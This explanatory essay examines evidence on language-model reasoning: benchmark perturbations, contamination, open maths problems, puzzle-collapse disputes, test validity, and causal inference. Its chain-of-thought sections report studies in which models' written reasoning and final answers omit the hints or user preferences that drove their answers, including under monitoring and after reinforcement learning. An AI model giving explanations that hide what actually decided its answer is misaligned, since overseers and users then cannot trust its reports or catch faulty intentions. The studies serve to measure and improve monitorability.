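In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 grade-school maths questions. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 tests of 100 questions. They kept the new numbers close to the old ones so that the arithmetic would not get harder.

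The researchers also made a version with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The study covered 25 models. These are the results for four of them:

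| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini (Microsoft) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably match patterns from their training data and cannot reason logically in a genuine sense. The results in the column for new names and numbers support this only weakly. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so o1-preview's drop to 92.7% is within it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov used the study as an example of missing statistical rigour in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with these critics about the right statistical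 test, but accept that these drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

They also took the variation in scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. But if a student had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, because √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) is 0.041. The variation is therefore no more evidence of fragile reasoning than the fact that Gemma gets about a fifth of the questions wrong.

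The drops in accuracy from the irrelevant clause are much too large to be chance, but some of the clauses invite misreading. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and o1-preview removed the donated items before comparing the prices. A person might do the same, since people rarely add a condition to a question for no reason. The mistake on the kiwi question is harder to excuse this way.

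One result doesn't fit the conclusion about pattern matching well. When the researchers lengthened the questions with two relevant clauses, Gemma's accuracy fell to 41.8%, but o1-preview scored 94.0%, about the same as on the shorter questions.

The essay *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still commonly cite the study, although every model in the table is now out of date. Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave six recent models the same problem in formal terms and in scientific language. On the formal version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer in every case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 92%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 73%. The scientific wording affected the Claude models more than the GPT models, so the models that did best on the formal version were not the least sensitive to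 wording.

### Changed rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the method by altering a rule that normally applies. One of their tasks was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries over when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base 9, 35 + 27 is 63 rather than 62, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over.

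GPT-4 almost always added correctly in base 10 but did much worse in base 9. Its performance also dropped under changed rules in most of the eleven tasks, which included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the Python programming language that counts from one instead of zero. GPT-4 usually still did better than chance under the changed rules, so it was not relying only on recall. The researchers also asked simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood each change.

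People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, so a gap of this kind shows dependence on practice but doesn't by itself rule out reasoning. The more informative comparison is with a person who has paper and plenty of time. Reasoning models can work similarly, writing out each carry before they answer. The cipher results for o1-preview suggest that writing out the steps raises accuracy on unfamiliar versions but doesn't close the gap.

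A more demanding test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, whose rules the player has to discover by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software, a score that is hard to explain by recall of the particular games. A second score from the same day was very different, for reasons related to the software around the model.

### New questions written to match an old test

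A model can answer a test question from memory if the question was in its training data. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and GSM8K is an obvious candidate because it has been public since 2021. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new questions without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K in difficulty and did not publish it.

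Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, and the drop was fairly consistent within certain model families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, which is what memorisation would produce. So contamination had inflated some scores, but it could not explain most of the correct answers.

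Later tests often keep some questions secret from the start. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting models that have been fitted to the public one. But secrecy can be incomplete. *FrontierMath Tier 4* is a test of very hard mathematics from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions because it had funded the project, while Epoch AI held back the other 20.

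The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe its second round, in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This is good evidence that the systems can solve new problems, but seven is the combined total for all four systems, so no single system can have done better than that.

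### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot recall a solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had not known about those papers.

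Bloom later worked with Epoch AI on a more careful test. He chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult, all open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access or human help.

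Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, disproving one about colouring infinite networks and proving one about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including a disproof of a conjecture that Erdős first posed in 1931. Its 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed. Astra's attempts, including the failed ones, cost over $220,000 in total.

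By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had already been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them. Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had produced with an unreleased model.

Even one checked solution to a problem like these refutes the claim that language models can only repeat stored answers, because a system limited to stored answers would solve none of them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof". The model may still have combined known techniques in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often do this, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. But human mathematicians work this way too, so it would be odd to count it as recall only when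 a model does it.

Outsiders also can't always check what a model has seen. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that there is no evidence that the mathematicians' private work trained the model. It also reports that OpenAI initially could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

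### Why a proof says little about the success rate

A new proof shows that a model can succeed, but not how often. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce successes and not failures, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as "a numerator without a denominator". Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that included the failures. The success rate was one to two percent, and most of the successes were on the easier problems.

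Most announcements don't include enough information to calculate a success rate. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them (Willison (2026)). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the larger release in October contained 722 preprints covering 372 groups of results, from a model that had tried thousands of questions. Assuming each group answered one question, the model succeeded about 9% of the time if it tried 4,000 questions and under 5% if it tried 8,000.

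Some of the October proofs were also wrong. OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so human readers had to check most of them for mistakes.

A Lean check is very strong evidence, but only for the exact statement in the code. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is probably a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI has also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. As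 of November it had not released the 1,147-page proof, so the claim shouldn't count for much yet.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known recent argument that models can't reason is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They used four puzzles because they could make each one gradually harder without changing its rules.

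In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them.

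The researchers compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that answer directly. On easy puzzles the direct models did about as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models did better. Past a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero, which the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, barely helped.

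The most relevant result for recall was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing examples might be rare on the web.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. He made three main objections:

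- The full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is longer than the models were able to write.
- With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study had scored models as failing these puzzles.
- When asked for a program that prints the moves, models could handle 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves.

Lawsen later said the reply started as a joke and contained mistakes. But its point about River Crossing is correct, and the problem it describes is a serious flaw in the original study.

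The limit on output length can explain only some of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000. But a solution for 10 discs needs only about 10,000, and accuracy had already collapsed at that size.

A long list of moves can also produce a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, which is 77% for 8 discs, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12. The success rate drops steeply even though the model is equally good at every move. This effect doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, or why Claude failed a puzzle with 11 moves.

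In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which reduced the effect of the length limit, but the models still had difficulty at around 8 discs. On River Crossing, once the researchers removed the unsolvable cases, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because puzzles of that size are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then the same short routine can be repeated until everyone is across.

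The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models of mid-2025 could not dependably carry out a long, exact procedure by writing every step themselves, even when they had the procedure in front of them. This limitation doesn't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion, and the River Crossing results should not be used as evidence that it was.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the paper's results with successes that soon followed. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt. The two kinds of result are compatible because finding a proof and writing out a thousand routine moves without error are different abilities. People, too, are often better at the first than the second.

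### Does the test measure reasoning?

The Tower of Hanoi experiment was presented as a test of reasoning but depended heavily on error-free copying. This is a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, or standard tests. They found that many benchmarks define the ability being tested vaguely or in a way that other researchers would dispute.

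The problem can affect careful tests too. The Erdős benchmark measures both whether a model can find a proof and whether it can write that proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because it needed a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could therefore have good ideas about many of the 68 conjectures and still score close to zero.

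Lists of failures have a different weakness, which is that they can't show how common the failures are. They collect failures in the way that company announcements collect successes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey by researchers at Caltech and Stanford, separates flaws that come from how the models are built, limitations in particular areas, and answers that change after small changes to a question. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, the critic Gary Marcus takes the survey as confirmation that reasoning remains a core problem even for models marketed as reasoning models. The survey does make it hard to argue that failures are confined to one or two odd puzzles.

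### Wrong answers in the answer key

A model's correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. This is a particular risk for tests made from questions that models fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that leading models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong answer in the key. Models would appear to fail nearly all of them, so these questions could make up about 27% of the 13,000. Expert reviewers then have to find the faulty questions.

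The exam's reviewers seem to have missed a fair number of errors in its answer key. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence directly conflicted with the key's answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

The organisers also lowered scores on the exam by rejecting questions that leading models could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Because of this selection, these low scores are weak evidence that the models are bad at expert questions in general.

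Automatic checkers can also be unreliable. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from another set of open problems because the answer-checking programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

### Small samples

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter most when a benchmark has few questions. Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems (3%), but its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be between about 1% and 10%. On those numbers alone, its lead over models that solved none could easily be luck.

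The repeated attempts are better evidence of a real difference. Although the headline score doesn't show this, Astra disproved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and proved the other in all four, while every other model failed on both in its single attempt at each.

### Prompts and harnesses

Scores can also vary significantly with wording, available tools and evaluation method, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models. Lawsen's request for a program instead of a list of moves is an extreme example, because it let models do a task they had failed.

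A test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools, manages the model's memory, and sets the number of attempts. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software designed for it.

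An error in the harness, the software that runs a test, can produce a false finding. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with chains of exceptions, originally reported that GPT-5.4 got 7 of 11 cases right when set to use little reasoning. The model's performance therefore seemed to depend on how much reasoning it did. When the researchers reran the same 11 cases with that setting confirmed, the model got all of them right. They withdrew the claim and said that a harness error most likely caused the original result.

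The harness does not always matter this much. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a more elaborate agent and an offline library of mathematics papers. In earlier tests on a different set of open conjectures, neither had affected accuracy.

### A checklist for claims about reasoning

These questions apply equally to claims that models can reason and claims that they can't.

1. Which model was tested, and when? A failure by GPT-4o is not evidence about a model from 2026 unless someone has repeated the test.
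2. What did the model have to do to pass? Compare this with the ability in the headline.
3. Could the question or its solution have been in the training data?
4. If the model failed, was the task solvable, was the wording clear, and did the model have room to write the answer?
5. How many attempts were there, including the ones nobody announced?
6. How large is the margin of error? For a score of 90% on 100 questions, it is about six points either way.
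7. Who checked the answer key, or the proof?
8. Did the models being compared use the same harness?

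## Does the written-out reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other. A reasoning model's chain of thought often has this form, so it is natural to read it as a record of how the model got its answer. Some researchers hope to use chains of thought to catch faulty logic or bad intentions before they do harm.

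This hope depends on the steps accurately describing how the model reached its answer. People often support that claim with evidence that writing out steps improves answers, but the steps could improve an answer without showing how the model reached it.

### Do written steps improve answers?

The written-out reasoning often shows how the answer was reached, because a model that has written down an intermediate result can use it later. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports how well models find the first mistake in a worked solution. When the task was sorting words, the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length found the mistake 51% of the time, and the ordinary version 3%. In multistep arithmetic, both versions found it about 76% of the time.

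Reasoning models can also do worse than ordinary ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on theory of mind, which is working out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, but on another the ordinary models scored higher in every comparison.

### What faithfulness means

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. Suppose a manager asks a model to compare two suppliers and mentions that she prefers the first. The model recommends the first supplier and cites only delivery times. If her preference determined the recommendation, the explanation is unfaithful, even if its claims are true and its argument is valid. It would be faithful if it gave her preference as the reason, even though that is a bad reason to recommend a supplier.

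A persuasive chain of thought is weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way. Language models learn from a huge number of explanations and can write a plausible one for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't check whether the written reasoning matches the process that produced it. Faithful and unfaithful reasoning would probably both persuade a reader, so researchers need a test that can tell them apart.

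### The hint test

One approach is to add a known influence and see whether the model reports it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C.
2. Ask the same question with a hint towards another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to B.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

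If the answer switches 200 times and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The rate includes only cases where the answer switched, because a hint that didn't affect the answer doesn't need to be mentioned.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the history of this test. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' explanations didn't mention the bias. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out such a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

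Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (ones that anyone can download), using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models mentioned the hint in about 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models mentioned 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

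These percentages are less certain than they appear because another language model usually judges whether a text mentions the hint. On the same texts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% with one judging method and 99% with another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from the more explicit hints and broader standard for what counts in Young's study, and from possible updates to the model. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

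Young's hints also always pointed to a wrong answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In some of the helpful cases, the model may have solved the puzzle without using the hint. But people often give models helpful hints in ordinary use, so a test with only wrong hints could overstate how often models report the hints they use.

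### Hints that arrive through tools

An assistant with access to someone's email can pick up their preferences without being told. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board votes on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives information about the user's politics. The information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

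The researchers counted a text only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's politics. Mentioning those politics was not enough. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message, although the wording was identical. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the user's preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

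Part of this gap may come from coincidence rather than unfaithfulness. Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers took the side the user preferred, so some of those answers could have matched by chance. If tool results influence models less, more of the matches there will be coincidences, where the preference had no effect for the reasoning to report.

Training may be one source of unfaithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. During training, the model came to follow wrong hints much more often, but it still rarely mentioned hints. One would expect this from the reward, because using a hint usually produced a right answer and mentioning it added no reward.

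### Damaging a step

Researchers use the hint test to look for causes of an answer that the written reasoning leaves out. They also test whether the written steps affect the answer at all. They take a partly finished solution, introduce an error into one step, remove everything after it and let the model continue. If the final answer follows from the altered step, the text affected the answer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested how 13 models responded to five kinds of damage to written-out reasoning, using 100 grade-school maths problems for each kind. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives half of them away. The researchers changed "42 + 14 = 56" in the reasoning to "42 + 14 = 54". GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

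These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with continuing from an undamaged solution:

| Model | Wrong arithmetic | Changed units | False claim added | Steps removed | Irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
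| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

With 100 problems, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The results for changed units are also hard to interpret, because some questions didn't specify a unit and an answer in seconds might have been correct. But wrong arithmetic clearly misled the small models, and it misled the large ones much less.

These partial solutions came from the dataset, whereas von Recum and colleagues altered chains of thought that the models had written themselves. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and made seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything written so far. A model counted as recovering if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models almost always recovered. After the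 Wikipedia paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it.

Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful change, even though it kept the content of the steps. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in these texts express doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". The paraphrase cut this to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. In a separate test on logic problems, the researchers inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of thought early in the text. Adding "Wait" after it raised the share of problems on which the models recovered by about 21 percentage points.

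The word "Wait" contains no information about the problem, but it changed the answers. So the reasoning text affects what these models do, including in ways that a reader following only the logic would miss.

### What it means when a model ignores an error

A model that reaches the right answer despite a false step may have corrected the error, which would be a sign of careful reasoning. It is also possible that the model would have given the same answer whatever the text contained, in which case the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

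Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They put errors into steps of Gemma 2 9B's solutions to grade-school maths problems. By this measure, the answers of Google's model hardly depended on the steps, since it followed the error in only 3.9% of cases. It openly corrected the error in 1.6% and carried on to the right answer without comment in 94.5%.

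But the split between correcting an error and ignoring it depended heavily on how the cases were sorted. Jia and Mu had a language model sort them, and tried four versions of its instructions on all the continuations that had not followed the error, including those from harder tests. The share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Only the number of followed errors stayed the same. Models can also correct an error without naming it. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, Mistral Large first proposed to review the partial solution for mistakes, then used the right figure and never mentioned the wrong one.

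Even if the model clearly ignores the error, the original step may have been useful, because the model can redo the calculation from the question, which is still in the prompt. Similarly, a student who spills coffee on a line of working can redo it, even if the line was needed to reach the answer.

### When the text has to carry the computation

There is a good argument that, on some problems, the written-out reasoning must be part of the computation that produces the answer. A network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers.

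Jia and Mu's results on arithmetic support this. When they changed a number in a solution to a hard multi-step problem, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on grade-school problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B followed it about 78% of the time on the hard problems and 12% on the grade-school ones. The size of the error made little difference.

Other results in the study fit the argument less well. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma followed inserted errors in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for the global facts subject. Recalling a fact doesn't require a long computation. A more likely explanation is that a model follows a confidently stated error when it can't reliably recall the fact. This could also explain some of the effect in arithmetic, since a model that can't easily do a sum also can't easily check it.

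Training also matters. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors in 17% of cases on the hardest set of tasks, compared with 41% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. It may have learned to check its work, in which case the low rate would not mean that its written reasoning had no effect on its answers. Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A much larger model may not need to write out its steps on problems where these models do.

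The argument is also compatible with the results of the hint tests. A model needs almost no computation to switch to the option that a professor recommends, so it can switch without mentioning the recommendation. Its chain of thought can contain every calculation it needed and still omit the hint that led it to choose one option over another.

### What a reader can infer from an explanation

An explanation is most useful as an argument that the reader can check. If every step of a proof or calculation is correct, the conclusion is sound however the model reached it. Checking works less well for a recommendation or a diagnosis, because every stated reason can be correct while the explanation still leaves out what decided the answer.

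A false step in the written reasoning is a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong, because models often reach the right answer despite a mistake along the way. If the text mentions an influence, that is some evidence that the influence affected the answer, but leaving it out is much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

The explanation in the final answer deserves less trust than the chain of thought behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had changed an answer from one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% in neither. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. Users of several leading commercial models see only a summary of the chain of thought, which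 may leave out more.

A user who suspects a particular influence can run a version of the hint test. The manager with two suppliers could ask again in new conversations, first without stating a preference and then stating a preference for the other supplier. She should repeat each version a few times, because answers vary by chance. If the recommendation changes with her stated preference, that preference probably influenced it, even though the three paragraphs about delivery times didn't mention it.

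## Can language models infer causes?

When the manager changes her stated preference and asks again, she is running a small experiment. If the recommendation changes too, she has better evidence about its cause than she could get from rereading old conversations. A language model can't run experiments during pretraining because it only receives existing text, so it isn't obvious that it can learn what causes what.

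### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining:

- Association is what one observation indicates about another. How often do patients who received treatment A recover? In symbols, this is P(recovery | A).
- Intervention is what happens if someone acts. How many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone A? This is P(recovery | do(A)).
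- A counterfactual is what would have happened if a particular case had gone differently. Would this patient, who received B and did not recover, have recovered with A?

Observed frequencies answer questions about association, but they can be badly misleading about interventions. A well-known example compares the success rates of two treatments for kidney stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
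| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but worse overall, because large stones are harder to treat and doctors mostly used A for them. Of the 350 patients who received A, 263 had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 who received B.

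To estimate what would happen if everyone received the same treatment, one can weight the success rate for each stone size by its share of all 700 patients, which is 51% for small stones and 49% for large ones:

P(success | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

P(success | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

A is about five points better. This calculation assumes that nothing except stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

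Suppose the same numbers came from a different study, in which coin flips decided who received A or B, and the first two rows show patients whose blood pressure was low or high a month later. B seems to work partly by lowering blood pressure, since 270 of its patients end up in the low group, compared with 87 of A's. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide this benefit, so the totals are the right comparison, and they show that B is better. The numbers are the same in both studies, so a doctor can't tell from them alone which treatment to choose.

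According to the causal hierarchy theorem, as Richens and Everitt (2024) summarise it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, even complete knowledge of observed frequencies is almost always not enough to answer every question about interventions.

Experiments don't settle every counterfactual either. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial survive, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who died without the drug would also have died with it in the first case, but would have survived in the second.

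### The causal parrot argument

The theorem seems to imply that a system trained only on observations can't learn the effects of actions, no matter how large it is. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that text is an exception because it can state causal facts directly. Someone could work out that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many cities and mountains, or they could read it in an encyclopedia. A model trained on the encyclopedia can give the right answer without having inferred it.

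They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the causal fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the training loss. They admit that this would be extremely difficult to verify, because someone would have to find the relevant facts in the training data and show that repeating them was the best way to lower the loss. So they tested only whether models answer causal questions correctly.

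Some of their own results fit the conjecture poorly. They asked questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, although GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". An encyclopedia has no causal facts about Quab. GPT-4 could have learned from text that causes form chains, but a system that learns and applies such a general rule is doing more than repeating facts.

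### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Text also contains reports of experiments, which describe what researchers changed and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, ask whether a learner could become a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments. They argue that this is possible in principle if the learner can later run its own experiments. If it has learned how to discover the causal facts about a new system, it doesn't need to have read them.

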